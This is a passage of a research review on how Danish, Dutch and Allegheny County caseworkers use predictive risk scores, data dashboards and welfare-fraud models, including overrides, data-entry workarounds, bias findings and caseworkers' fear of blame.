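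In another case from the interviews, a routine entry depended on the caseworker's judgement. A woman had used cannabis heavily for years, which did not legally excuse her from applying for jobs. Her caseworker registered her as on sick leave until their next meeting so that she could concentrate on starting treatment. The caseworker expected that she would otherwise stay away from treatment or miss appointments at the job centre, and then lose money. An algorithm that followed the rules would have kept her applying for jobs, while the records available to an algorithm that learned from past cases would have shown only that she was ill.

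### Advice to show to a manager or a client

Caseworkers at the workshop valued AI partly because it could help them persuade others. A job centre has to pay doctors for medical documents, and a manager must approve the cost. A caseworker who thought the documents were necessary could point to the algorithm's advice as a second opinion. This would help even if the caseworker learned nothing new from the advice.

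The caseworkers saw a similar use for the tool with clients. One imagined telling a client that an internship was a good idea because it had helped "the majority of the people who have been in your situation". This would sound more convincing than a recommendation based on the few similar cases one caseworker could remember.

But a manager can use the same advice to refuse a caseworker's request. If the algorithm recommends against paying for medical documents, a caseworker who wants them has to argue against the recommendation as well as the budget. The examples from the workshop all assume the algorithm's recommendation would match the caseworker's. Clients may also find it hard to question a statistic, especially when refusing an internship could cost them money.

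The national tool could not have supported this kind of argument anyway. It predicted who was likely to remain unemployed, so a caseworker could use it to show a manager that a client was at risk, but not that a medical report or a gentler internship would reduce the risk. This may be one reason so few caseworkers connected the prediction to the help they offered. Flügge and colleagues also noticed that caseworkers struggled to understand the prediction and were unsure of its value.

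### A prediction that set the calendar

Caseworkers in Lyngby-Taarbæk, a municipality north of Copenhagen, had less freedom to ignore the predictions they were given. In December 2020 their job centre began testing ASTA, a commercial tool from the Danish IT company Schultz. Flügge, Møller and colleagues (2022) report in *Algoritmer til beslutningsstøtte i det offentlige* on 16 interviews with four caseworkers and ten hours of observation between May and October 2021. The job centre chose the four, who had between two and 20 years' experience.

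The national tool had required jobseekers to answer questions, but ASTA calculated the risk automatically from 50 pieces of information in the job centre's own system and other databases. It produced a new assessment in each of the first four weeks of unemployment. Caseworkers called the results red, yellow and green, for high, medium and low risk.

The colour affected how soon the jobseeker first met a caseworker. The job centre invited people with a red or yellow result to a first meeting after four to six weeks, and those with a green result after six to eight, or earlier if there was room in the calendar. After the meeting, people in the green group normally took an online course in job hunting, while the others were supposed to see a personal job adviser every week. Managers wanted to avoid spending time on people who would soon find work on their own. The centre had been short of staff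 and had not held enough meetings.

The four caseworkers found that the number of people given each colour did not match their experience of how many found work quickly. Sometimes they could not explain why a person had received a particular colour. Neither they nor their managers knew how accurate the tool was, and some of the 50 pieces of information seemed irrelevant to them.

These complaints do not show that ASTA was wrong, because Flügge and colleagues did not compare its accuracy with the caseworkers'. They also point out that poor training could explain some of the problems. The caseworkers' experience may also mislead them. Someone who finds a job within a month may never come to a meeting, so caseworkers mostly remember the people who took longer.

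The caseworkers said ASTA did not seem to affect their judgement. That may be true of their decisions in meetings, but the tool had already influenced when those meetings took place. A person with a green result who needed help might have waited two weeks longer for someone to notice. When the researchers wrote their report, the job centre was still deciding whether to keep ASTA.

### Four attempts in child protection

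Danish municipalities must assess a report about a child's welfare within 24 hours. The number of reports rose from 97,288 in 2015 to 138,099 in 2021, which was one reason for developing predictive tools. In *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, Ratner and Schrøder studied all four Danish attempts to build algorithmic models for this work between 2017 and 2022. They gave two of the municipalities pseudonyms.

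| Model | What its developers intended | Contact with caseworkers | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladsaxe | Find families at risk before anyone reported a concern | None in practice | Stopped after a public controversy that began in 2018 |
| University research project | Score the risk to a child after a report | A pilot on reports that staff had already decided | Researchers dropped plans to test it on real cases in 2022 |
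| Municipality X | Pick out urgent reports | Staff saw the results at weekly meetings | Still running in the background in 2022, without influencing decisions |
| Municipality Y | Find reports in an email inbox and mark urgent ones | A group of staff tried it at work | Closed in 2022 |

Gladsaxe's model went furthest beyond what caseworkers already did. It would have combined information such as parents' unemployment, missed dental appointments and substance abuse, and a social worker would have offered help to the families it flagged. The project ended before any caseworker could use it. The national government had presented the model as part of a plan for so-called ghettos, and critics objected to the surveillance of families.

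After that, developers narrowed what their models did. Managers in municipalities X and Y deliberately avoided predicting a child's future, and X withheld the results from staff until they had made their decisions. Caseworkers therefore had few chances to accept or reject a prediction in a live case.

### What child protection caseworkers did with the models

Caseworkers in municipality Y treated the model as a search function. The project manager had introduced it as a new colleague, "Naomi Notifications", who needed no sleep but was as inexperienced as an intern. Staff were supposed to correct its mistakes for three months so that it could improve. According to an internal evaluation, they gave little feedback because they did not think the model could get better.

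The evaluation treated this as a failure, but the caseworkers' description was reasonable, since the model looked for emails containing words that suggested urgency, which is close to what a search function does. The project manager later told Ratner and Schrøder that the team had stopped using the model when it began marking emails incorrectly. A new manager then asked what it cost, and the municipality decided that 40,000 kroner a year was too much for a tool that made no difference.

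An evaluation in municipality X reported that the model was not very accurate and that caseworkers did not trust it. The caseworkers saw its classifications only after ranking the reports themselves, so they could compare the two. They may simply have judged correctly that the model was weak, but the published account does not include their reasons or how many of them distrusted it.

Jørgensen and Nissen (2022), in *Making sense of decision support systems in child protection*, describe a tool tested in Copenhagen that was trained on about 15,000 earlier reports and the decisions social workers had made about them. It analysed the text of each new report and suggested whether the report was urgent. If the person reporting had ticked a box for suspected violence, the tool marked the report as urgent without analysing the text. Two of Ratner and Schrøder's municipalities are anonymous, so the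 Copenhagen tool may be one of their four cases.

Social workers at one local centre used the tool for three months in 2021. New and inexperienced staff were more likely to consult it, especially when many reports came in. Similarly, in Allegheny County, junior screeners' decisions followed the score slightly more closely than senior screeners' did. But the Copenhagen evaluation found the tool had little value overall, because staff did not have the problem it was meant to solve. They sorted each report within an hour, and neither they nor their managers found it hard to recognise urgent ones.

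The choice of centre made this result more likely. Copenhagen had picked the centre as a safe place for a test because its procedure was already fast and systematic. The evaluators thought a centre that struggled with its reports might have benefited more. The test therefore shows that experienced staff with a good routine did not need the tool, but it gives little evidence about whether overworked staff elsewhere would.

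Other Danish caseworkers had described their assessments as much less certain. In *Algorithmic constructions of risk*, Ratner and Elmholdt (2023) describe a study done before the university research project. Most caseworkers in that study said that assessing reports involved doubt, and they varied in how much information they collected before deciding. They agreed that more and better-described categories could help.

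The study's report concluded that a statistical tool might support caseworkers, but a caseworker could want clearer categories without wanting a risk score. The answers also fit those from Copenhagen if staff can easily recognise an emergency but are less sure about the long-term danger to a child who is safe today.

The university project tested a prototype with social workers, who applied it to reports they or their colleagues had already decided. The pilot took place in two municipalities, Silkeborg and Hjørring, according to CPH Tech Policy Brief. The model's developers, Villumsen, Rosholm and colleagues (2024), explain in *Ethical considerations in research when building predictive risk modelling* that it gave each child a score from 1 to 10, with a sheet listing the information behind the score. As in Douglas County, the score did not reflect the content of the new report.

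The developers improved the model and its display after the pilot, but they write little about how the social workers reacted. They planned a second pilot to observe whether staff understood the score, could challenge it and could explain it to families, but postponed it because of doubts about the law. They never ran the randomised trial that was to follow. These two studies would have provided the most useful evidence about caseworkers.

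### What managers, developers and critics said

The managers and developers had many ideas about how caseworkers would benefit. Copenhagen's top manager for child welfare hoped the tool would free staff to spend more time with families. A digital consultant there, a trained social worker, suggested it might also reveal mistakes that social workers had been making for years. In municipality X, a senior manager compared the model to an experienced colleague whom caseworkers could consult.

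None of these views came from the caseworkers who were to use the tools, and some staff might have found the views alarming. Social workers who are told that a tool will save time may react differently if they learn it could also be used to check past decisions. Jørgensen and Nissen argue that Copenhagen involved social workers too late, after managers and technical staff had defined the problem.

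The university project's developers defended their model mainly on its accuracy. When one child was placed outside the home within 120 days and another was not, the model had given the first child the higher risk score about 86 percent of the time. They hoped it would draw attention to children whom social workers had overlooked. But Villumsen and colleagues themselves acknowledge that good predictions on old records do not show that caseworkers would make better decisions with the score.

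Critics also doubted the predictions. *Failing Our Youngest*, an outside audit of the parts of the algorithm released through a freedom of information request, found inconsistent scores and discrimination by age. It advised local governments against using such algorithms. The developers say they removed age differences by ranking children of each age separately. This dispute doesn't show whether caseworkers trusted the score.

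Little of this research reports caseworkers' views in their own words. Ratner and Schrøder conducted 39 interviews with people such as project leaders, data scientists and municipal directors. *Decision support systems in child welfare services*, another study of the Copenhagen tool, drew on interviews with IT developers, strategists and consultants. Jørgensen and Nissen also interviewed managers and technical staff, and the digital consultant arranged and attended every interview. Apart from design workshops where caseworkers were asked what tools they would want, most of what is known about their views comes from other people's summaries in evaluations.

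### Why the two services differed

Caseworkers in both services kept using the parts of a tool that helped with familiar tasks. Job-centre staff found the ten questions useful for starting a conversation, and child protection staff in municipality Y used the model to search an inbox. They found predictions less useful on matters they thought they could judge themselves.

In principle, job-centre staff had more to gain from such an opinion, because they often need a manager to pay for something or a client to agree to it, and a computer's advice could strengthen their case. There is no comparable evidence that Danish child protection workers wanted a model for this purpose. They may well need to persuade managers to pay for help for a family, but the tools they tried only sorted reports by urgency, and nobody seems to have asked them whether they wanted a model to support such requests.

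Caseworkers' reactions also mattered more in some services than in others. STAR closed the national unemployment prediction tool partly because caseworkers did not use it. Public criticism and legal doubts stopped the Gladsaxe model and kept the university model away from real cases before caseworkers could have much influence, so neither should be counted as a tool that Danish social workers rejected.

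The published fieldwork on job centres may already be out of date. The interviews and observations described here ended by early 2022, and in 2025 Danish politicians agreed on a reform that gives municipalities more freedom to organise employment services and adapt them to each jobseeker. In *Projektbeskrivelse* (November 2025), KL, the association of Danish municipalities, set out plans for an AI project to support the reform. Caseworkers may find a tool harder to ignore when their own municipality builds it into the daily schedule, as Lyngby-Taarbæk did, than when a national agency offers it as an option.

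## How do Dutch welfare professionals work with data tools?

The most detailed accounts of Dutch caseworkers using data tools concern a dashboard in Rotterdam, which brought together the records of people on benefits but made no predictions. Some caseworkers liked it because it helped them plan their work. Others thought it took time away from their clients, and put off entering data or kept private lists. There is much less first-hand evidence from officials who handled cases selected by fraud-risk models. Published descriptions of the models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam cover the software and the official procedure, but include little about what staff did with flagged cases.

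### What the Rotterdam dashboard showed

In 2021 Rotterdam had more unemployed people on benefits than any other Dutch city. In the city's Work and Income department, caseworkers called work coaches help these people find jobs. That year the department began giving its teams a dashboard. In *The Digital Welfare State* (2026), Kersing examines how staff responded. In September and October 2021, Kersing interviewed 34 people for about an hour each, observed seven online meetings and workshops totaling nine hours, and read newsletters, plans and training slides.

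The dashboard gave each coach an overview of their clients, including age, gender, marital status, last contact, any health problems on record, and whether a CV or plan of action was missing. If a vacancy required a driving licence, the coach could filter the list for clients who had one and send them the advertisement. Team managers and quality officers, who check the teams' work, had their own linked dashboards.

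Coaches chose the filters and decided what to do with the results. They also entered much of the information themselves, through the department's main database, so they had more influence over what appeared on the screen than Allegheny County's call screeners, whose risk score came from records other people had made.

Rotterdam still uses the dashboard, according to Kersing. But the interviews with staff date from its first year, when many of them were still learning how it worked.

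### Client coaches and caseload managers

Kersing found that work coaches saw their job in two ways, best understood as ends of a scale. "Client coaches" thought personal contact was the core of the job and wanted to help each person in depth. "Caseload managers" also valued contact, but they thought more about the whole group and enjoyed planning. One of them liked "keeping track of all the numbers and keeping everything tidy".

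The coaches' responsibilities changed when the dashboard arrived. Team managers used to hand out files, about ten a week by one account. Now each coach had a caseload and had to decide whom to see first. This suited the caseload managers, but client coaches found it harder, and most struggled to give an example of how the dashboard improved the service. They did agree on one benefit, being able to look up everyone they had not seen for three months so that nobody was forgotten.

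Kersing concludes that the dashboard encourages a shift from client coach to caseload manager. The interviews cannot show such a shift directly, because they took place only once, with no earlier record of how the coaches saw themselves. Most of the coaches who helped introduce the dashboard had volunteered because they already liked working with data, so the contrast between the two groups may predate the tool. The interviews better support the narrower claim that the dashboard matched some coaches' idea of their job and conflicted with others'.

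The sample may also understate the criticism. Eighteen of the interviewees were team managers or quality officers, and most of the coaches had a special role in introducing the dashboard. Only five interviewees were regular work coaches.

Teams that worked with asylum seekers, former prisoners or people with several serious problems objected most strongly. Some respondents called the dashboard "mass production" and thought it particularly unsuitable for clients who needed more personal attention. These teams started using it late or not at all.

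### Keeping the records complete

The dashboard was of little use without complete data, and much was missing at first. The process manager, who led the dashboard's introduction, organised eight-week campaigns that each tackled one gap, such as out-of-date CVs. Coaches also received a weekly list of the data missing from their clients' records.

Some coaches changed their routines to stay off that list. One spent the first meeting with a new client filling in everything the dashboard required, including details that might not help that person, and only got to know the client at the second meeting. Others postponed the data entry, entered the bare minimum or kept unofficial "shadow lists" because they doubted the dashboard was useful. Rotterdam's coaches left data out mainly to have more time for their clients, whereas the Danish caseworkers in Gladsaxe had kept labels out of the file partly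 to protect theirs.

Even supporters of the dashboard sometimes entered data only for appearances. A "superuser", an experienced coach who taught colleagues to use it, described "filling just for the sake of filling" and explained, "You did the registration to avoid the control."

Coaches estimated that they spent 70 to 80 percent of their time on administration related to the dashboard, leaving 20 to 30 percent for personal contact with clients. These figures are impressions, and coaches would probably have had to do some of this administration without the dashboard, because the department already had a client database.

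High caseloads made the problem worse. Coaches had around 120 clients each and thought 80 would be manageable. To cope, some helped people who were ready for work first, because they needed less time, and others concentrated on clients who contacted them most.

Kersing also attributes coaches' preference for easier clients to competition between them, because their results had become more visible. The evidence for this is thin. The coach quoted in support talks about focusing on "clients who need the most attention" and then on people who will make progress. A caseload of 120 could produce the same behaviour without competition. Kersing did not measure whether more clients found jobs after the dashboard was introduced.

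### Does a complete record mean good service?

Staff had few rules for using the dashboard properly. Kersing calls this an "institutional void", a situation without generally accepted rules in which people have to work out the norms themselves. The teams were still arguing about those norms in late 2021.

Managers and coaches who liked the dashboard thought everyone should keep their data complete because this would help clients find jobs sooner. Client coaches and quality officers said that a complete record did not show whether anyone had received good help. One team manager gave the example of conversations about education, which interested the city's alderman, a member of the municipal executive. A coach could meet the dashboard's requirement by asking whether a client wanted education and recording a "yes", but the manager still wondered, "has someone felt heard?" Kersing reports that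 staff felt political pressure to collect such figures before an election.

Only a few people asked whether the dashboard gave a fair picture of clients. It lacked details such as work experience and job preferences. Clients had supplied some of these in an online questionnaire, but the answers did not transfer automatically, so coaches had to search individual files. One coach pointed out that single mothers with young children were a visible group and got plenty of help, but it was unclear whether any single fathers needed it.

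The dashboard could also make discrimination easier. Dutch employers may not ask for a particular age or gender in a job advertisement. But some coaches knew that employers in the port wanted men between 27 and 35 for heavy work, and that employers in health care often wanted women without children. The coaches selected clients to match, because they expected employers to reject anyone else and become harder to work with. They could have done this without the dashboard, which made no predictions, but its filters for age and gender made it quicker.

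### Who watches whom?

*Dashboard-driven change* (2025), an article from the same fieldwork, examines how the dashboard affected relations between coaches, team managers and quality officers. The process manager was a former work coach who had persuaded the department to hire her to design and introduce the dashboard. She could not order her old colleagues to use it, so she recruited willing staff in each team and gave them new responsibilities, which did not always work out as she had planned.

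| Role | What the process manager intended | What some staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Team manager | Support coaches in running their own caseloads | Gave more support, but also had to take back some of the monitoring |
| Quality officer | Monitor the data and the quality of service, and coach the team | Preferred to coach, and left monitoring to the team manager |
| Key-user | Collect colleagues' suggestions for improving the dashboard | Gained influence over what data everyone had to record |
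| Superuser | Teach colleagues to use the dashboard | Also checked colleagues' results |

Neither team managers nor quality officers were keen to police the coaches. One quality officer refused to tell people that they had completed 30 percent of something when the target was 80, saying, "That is the manager's job." Most quality officers were former work coaches, which may explain their reluctance.

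Some superusers monitored their colleagues without being asked. One compared colleagues' scores out of competitiveness and because managers would call if the team did badly. Another secretly checked a quality officer's work by going through the list of missing data the officer sent out, while complaining that the list was a waste of work.

Coaches could now also compare themselves with each other. A key-user called this "healthy competition" and liked to ask high-scoring colleagues how they did it. A regular work coach said it felt "like a battle". Team managers competed too. One enjoyed seeing at least as many clients leave benefits for work as in similar teams.

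Many coaches had feared that managers would use the dashboard only to check up on them. Kersing found that this fear had largely faded, although the number of clients who left benefits still mattered more than whether those clients stayed in work. Monthly conversations with managers had also changed. One manager now asked coaches what problems they were having instead of going through individual files.

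Coaches disagreed about whether they had gained or lost autonomy. Superusers liked being able to look things up without asking anyone, but one team told its manager that it had lost all sense of autonomy and was "just updating lists all the time". Both reactions make sense, because coaches had more control over the order of their work but less say over what they recorded.

The specialised teams had the least influence. Key-users could request a change to the dashboard only if it would benefit every team, and the regular teams greatly outnumbered the specialised ones. The process manager eventually left two specialised teams out of the project.

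Kersing concludes that data tools give power to staff who have the skills to use them, and can leave others feeling alienated from their work. Benefit recipients interviewed for the dissertation felt pressured to hand over personal data without knowing what the city would do with it. Some overshared to prove that they could not work, while others tried to give as little as possible. A record may therefore be misleading even when the coach has entered everything correctly.

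### A profile with advice attached

In the autumn of 2019, caseworkers at Werkplein Drentsche Aa, a benefits office in the north of the Netherlands, tried a tool that gave them a profile of each new client and advice on how to treat that person. De Winter and Hertogh (2020), who ran the test, describe it in *Slimme Handhaving in de praktijk*.

Forty-five applicants answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to the rules and the office. Software scored each applicant on five attitudes, from commitment to evasion, and suggested an approach to encourage them to follow the rules. It did not estimate anyone's chance of committing fraud. Caseworkers could also see whether the applicant expected the office to behave like a guide, a teacher or a police officer.

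De Winter and Hertogh interviewed all six caseworkers on the intake team, who had worked there for an average of 15 years. The caseworkers said that the profiles generally fitted their clients and that they were satisfied with the advice. But they preferred to hold conversations in their own way, and thought the tool would be more useful to new colleagues. One saw little personal benefit in it. The researchers had to keep reminding the caseworkers to look at the profiles before meetings, which suggests they were less interested in the tool than their praise implied.

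None of the six discussed a profile with the client, and no client asked about it, though clients told the researchers that they would have liked feedback on their profiles. The applicants scored 4.1 out of 5 on a measure of socially desirable answers, so some may have presented themselves as more cooperative than they were. A client could hardly correct a misleading profile without knowing what it contained.

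The same office had a separate fraud scorecard, which rated 53 percent of these applications "green" and 47 percent "orange". Since 84 percent of the applicants received a benefit, at least about two-thirds of those rated orange must have received one, so an orange rating did not amount to a refusal. The interview findings are about the new profile, however, and don't cover what the caseworkers thought an orange rating meant or how they treated people who received one.

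In February 2020 de Winter and Hertogh discussed their results with three municipal officials and three staff from UWV, the national agency that pays unemployment benefits. These officials recognised the caseworkers' attachment to their own methods. De Winter and Hertogh suggested combining their questionnaire with the Werkverkenner, UWV's profiling tool for jobseekers. They did not study how UWV caseworkers used that tool, and only one of the three UWV participants had a frontline job, so the meeting cannot replace interviews with the people who use it.

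### What were officials told about people flagged for fraud?

From 2018 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose which benefit recipients to re-examine, selecting those with the highest risk scores. The consultancy Accenture had developed a pilot version. After an evaluation, Accenture said that fraud was difficult to detect but that the model could predict "unlawfulness", meaning problems with a benefit. An official who received a selected case therefore had some reason to expect a problem, but not necessarily fraud.

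Kersing studied how the city council discussed this model, not how officials carried out the re-examinations. In 2021 the responsible alderman wrote that the mathematics made the model hard to understand fully. Two data analysts explained it to councillors by showing how a few rules could sort apples into those to sell and those to make into sauce. The example shows how a model sorts cases in general, but not why it selected a particular client, which an official needs to know before questioning that person.

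Journalists' later revelations also concerned the model rather than its users. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) describe how reporters tested the model on anonymised data about residents. The journalists found that it unfairly singled out young single mothers. The city admitted that it had never tested for disproportionate selection of vulnerable groups, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

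In December 2021 a benefit recipient described Rotterdam's inspections to a council committee, saying that municipal employees came into people's homes in groups of three and searched everything, even the laundry basket. It is unclear whether the model had selected any of the people whose homes were searched.

Amsterdam's procedure is better documented. In 2023 the city piloted a model called Smart Check on new benefit applications. The Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the national algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, describes the intended procedure. Smart Check would label each application as worth investigating or not. An enforcement official would then check whether each flagged application really needed an investigation. If it did, a second enforcement official would investigate and give an opinion, and an official from the income department would make the final decision.

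Officials were supposed to be able to see which data had led to the label. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, on topics such as income, assets, housing and earlier benefits. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city chose a type of model designed to be easy to interpret and flagged applications with a risk score above 0.56.

Even a clear explanation of this kind doesn't show that an application is wrong. If an earlier benefit and a recent move had raised an applicant's score, the official would know what had contributed to the flag but would still have to look for evidence. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

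The procedure allowed officials to disagree with the model. The first enforcement official could send a flagged application back for ordinary processing, and income staff could refer an application that Smart Check had not flagged. The city also wrote instructions and provided training to discourage officials from trusting the model too much.

Smart Check still changed the work. Previously, a caseworker decided which applications looked doubtful. During the pilot, the model made that first selection, and an enforcement official had to confirm or reject it. The model was also trained on past investigations, and the city admitted that officials had used subjective judgement to label them. The model's advice to officials may therefore have repeated some of those earlier judgements.

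Accounts of the results conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations and hardly changed the chance of finding an application that deserved one. Women and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than men and non-Dutch applicants. openresearch.amsterdam reports that the city's final evaluation found fewer false positives and apparently better performance than under the old method, but could not establish whether the model discriminated. The city announced in November 2023 that it would shelve Smart Check.

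A false positive here is a flagged application that turned out not to need investigation, so officials' checks evidently contradicted the model in some cases. Neither account explains how officials reached these judgements, whether they consulted the data behind a label, or whether they felt able to reject one. Fraud investigators had worked on Smart Check alongside data scientists for years, according to a feature republished by the Pulitzer Center. But the feature describes the enthusiasm of Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, not that of an official who handled the flagged applications.

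Utrecht had a fraud model too, which it used from January 2021 to March 2022, according to the Municipality of Utrecht.

### Do the dashboard findings apply to fraud models?

The evidence on dashboards is very different in kind from the evidence on fraud models. The dashboard evidence comes from 34 interviews and nine hours of observation in one city department in autumn 2021. The six interviews at Drentsche Aa concern a profile of clients' attitudes. The evidence on the fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam consists of official procedures, software tests, and statements by politicians and managers. It includes no interviews with the officials who received the cases.

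Some of the dashboard findings probably do not apply to Smart Check. Coaches disliked the dashboard largely because they had to keep it up to date and their colleagues could see the gaps. Smart Check used application data and the population register, so officials did not have to collect extra information. The dashboard also encouraged competition by showing each coach's results. A list of flagged applicants would not do that unless managers also counted how many cases each official closed.

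A coach who filters for driving licences knows why a client is on the list and can easily check whether the client has a licence. An official who receives a fraud flag, however, starts with a suspicion that someone has broken the rules. That suspicion could influence how the official reads an unclear bank statement, but interviews about a dashboard cannot show whether it does. The official also cannot judge the model from a single case, since even an accurate model will flag some people who have done nothing wrong.

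Professionals' preference for working in their own way is more likely to carry over to other tools, because it appeared both in Rotterdam and at Drentsche Aa, where the tools were quite different. If a city trained a model on Rotterdam's dashboard data, the unreliable records could affect that model too, as Wisconsin's altered scores could if a model were trained on them.

But staff in both places could ignore their tool with few consequences. A Rotterdam coach who did so might appear on a weekly list of missing data, and a caseworker at Drentsche Aa might get a reminder from a researcher. An official who dismisses a fraud flag may later have to explain why the city paid someone who was not entitled to the money, so they might follow a tool they would otherwise ignore.

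## Are caseworkers afraid of being blamed?

Some caseworkers are afraid of being blamed. Call screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County told researchers they worried about overruling the risk score too often, and some followed high scores against their own judgement. There is less evidence that caseworkers fear public blame for a child's death, or blame for a mistake the tool made. In the interviews, staff mostly described blame they expected, so the interviews can't show how often anyone was blamed.

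These fears would affect caseworkers' decisions in different ways.

| Fear | Who would do the blaming | What a frightened caseworker might do |
|---|---|---|
| A reprimand for departing from the tool | Managers | Follow the tool, whether it favours investigating or closing the case |
| Public blame when a child or claimant comes to harm | Reporters, politicians, courts | In child welfare, investigate when in doubt, whatever the score |
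| Blame for the tool's own error | Anyone who later discovers the error | Check the records before relying on the score |

### What is a moral crumple zone?

Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash, except that the operator protects the machine rather than the driver.

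One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened as planned but jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators judged its level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

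Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made it worse, but the designers had given them a control room that did not show the true state of the reactor, and the plant's managers had tolerated trouble from the clogged pipe for weeks to avoid shutting the reactor down. Elish argues that the operators were blamed more than their control over events justified.

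Elish did not study caseworkers or draw up a checklist, but the definition and the cases suggest what must be true for a caseworker to be in a moral crumple zone:

- Something goes wrong, and people look for someone to blame.
- The caseworker had limited control over what happened, for instance because nobody could see the reasons for a score or because managers discouraged overrides.
- The caseworker still receives more of the blame than that control justifies.
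- The tool escapes its share, along with the people who built it, bought it or set the rules for using it.

A caseworker who fears blame may expect to end up in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", but is not in one until someone blames them. An agency can also scapegoat a caseworker when no software is involved, but Elish uses the term only for cases in which people keep treating the technology as faultless.

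### Monthly meetings about overrides

In July 2021, several call screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure not to disagree with the tool "too often". They had attended or heard about monthly meetings where an internal analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the mandatory rule, under which the highest scores led to an investigation by default. Staff did not know whether there was a fixed limit on overrides, but in some months they felt they had exceeded an unspoken one.

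One supervisor said "someone's watching" to make sure that staff investigated most of these reports. Another interviewee, evidently also a supervisor, described screeners asking whether they really had to recommend an investigation when the score was high but the allegation was minor. The interviewee talked it through with them because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Kawakami and colleagues usually identified speakers by a code but left the codes off their most sensitive quotations, including these. Only four supervisors took part, so coworkers might otherwise have guessed who was speaking.

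*Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, addresses whether caseworkers will be afraid to "defy the score". The department replied that supervisors had full discretion, and that in the tool's first full year staff had investigated just 63 percent of reports with a mandatory score. Fear did not stop staff from overriding the tool, but the figure doesn't measure how comfortable they felt doing so.

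In the same document, the department complained that its default rules had barely increased agreement with the tool. It was considering "a stronger approach" for very high and very low scores because many of the high-scoring children whose reports staff closed were older and had long histories with the agency. Hospital data showed that these children had a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm.

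When the researchers interviewed staff two years later, some thought they had become less likely to disagree with the tool. Managers may have increased the pressure in the meantime, but neither the interviews nor the county's figures show that they did.

Managers also had reason to check that staff were using the tool at all. In late 2017, the screening office was short-staffed and receiving more calls than usual. Screeners began sorting reports by how serious they seemed before running the score. A week or two later, some of the reports they had thought least serious turned out to have high scores. Frontline managers had not reported the problem, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services admitted that it was lucky to have noticed. It gave the office extra support and began monitoring how quickly reports moved through the process.

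A monthly count gives every override the same weight, whether a supervisor closed the report because the father is in jail or closed it carelessly. In its 2024 review, Allegheny County planned to give screeners tailored feedback on which overrides might improve decisions and which might make them worse. Such feedback would be more useful than a total, and perhaps less threatening, but to provide it the county would have to find out what happened to the families.

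No one interviewed described a formal reprimand for an override. Kawakami and colleagues relied on observation and interviews, so they could have missed disciplinary action that nobody mentioned. The Douglas County team was also describing a possibility when it worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score."

### When staff complained about a score

A supervisor who overrode the mandatory rule had to explain why in writing. The tool's designers wanted this step to make people reflect and to let them report scores that seemed wrong. Staff found it tedious, and some may have accepted a high score to avoid the extra work. The county's figures don't show whether supervisors agreed with a score out of fear of blame or to save time.

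One supervisor said nobody usually acknowledged these explanations. When staff did get a reply, it tended to defend the score. "We are told why we're wrong," one of them said. Some found the replies dismissive or even hostile and stopped sending feedback. Staff also discussed the tool's faults with each other less than before.

The people who replied may often have been right about the calculation. If so, their replies would have helped a screener who suspected a computer error, but not one who thought a two-year forecast was the wrong basis for the decision.

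The county did act on some complaints. In 2018 it added broad categories of allegation to the model at screeners' request. The department had preferred to leave the allegation out, but wrote that it "yielded" because the change gave staff more confidence in the score. It also stopped predicting new reports, partly because of staff feedback. Newer screeners may not have known that earlier complaints had led to changes.

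If staff stop complaining, the county may take longer to notice the next fault. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services said the experience of screeners and supervisors had helped reveal some of the tool's problems. In an early survey, nearly three-quarters of call screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they often did, though judging by the percentages, fewer than 20 people probably answered.

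### Supervisors between managers and investigators

The analytics team might question a supervisor's decision to close a high-scoring report, but sending the report on meant that an investigator had to visit the family. One screener guessed that the county would need at least 50 percent more investigators if staff only followed the tool, although the number would depend on the threshold for an investigation. One supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that investigators had complained about reports the supervisor had sent them under pressure from above. The supervisor called this "tricky" because investigators never see the score and the decision was hard to explain to them.

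The county withholds the score so it won't influence what investigators conclude about a family. This protects families, but supervisors then have to defend a decision without citing one of the main reasons for it. Three screeners and this supervisor wanted the tool to help them justify their decisions to the people affected.

The supervisor's account is the closest the Allegheny interviews come to describing a moral crumple zone. The investigators objected to a case that the supervisor had sent on under pressure, and they did not criticize the tool because they could not see the score. The example is mild, since the supervisor had the authority to override the tool and a colleague's complaint is much less serious than losing a job. It also rests on one person's account.

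### Blame when a child is harmed

The county set the threshold for the mandatory rule to capture as many children as possible who were at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injuries from abuse. It also keeps the scores, so if a child died after a supervisor overrode the rule, the file would show that the supervisor had closed the report despite a warning. The supervisor's written explanation might protect them if they had judged the case carefully, or it might look foolish in hindsight.

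The worries that Kawakami and colleagues record are mainly about managers and coworkers, though caseworkers could plausibly fear reporters and courts too.

Social workers can feel exposed to blame even without a risk score. Maguinness (2019), in *Big Stories and Little Stories*, interviewed 20 children's social workers in the Midlands and north-west of England and described them as working in "a climate of failure, blame and certainty". The study was about how they saw their role, not about software. In the Netherlands, several fatal family tragedies led to public criticism of youth care and changes in its procedures. Interviews carried out only after a risk score is introduced cannot show whether it made caseworkers more anxious, because they may have been just as anxious before.

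Defensive practice means choosing the decision that is easiest to justify later, even if another would be better for the family. In child welfare, that usually means investigating. Some decisions in Allegheny County fit this description. Staff were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, and they still investigated many reports with low scores. But a screener worried about the child would make the same decisions as one worried about blame.

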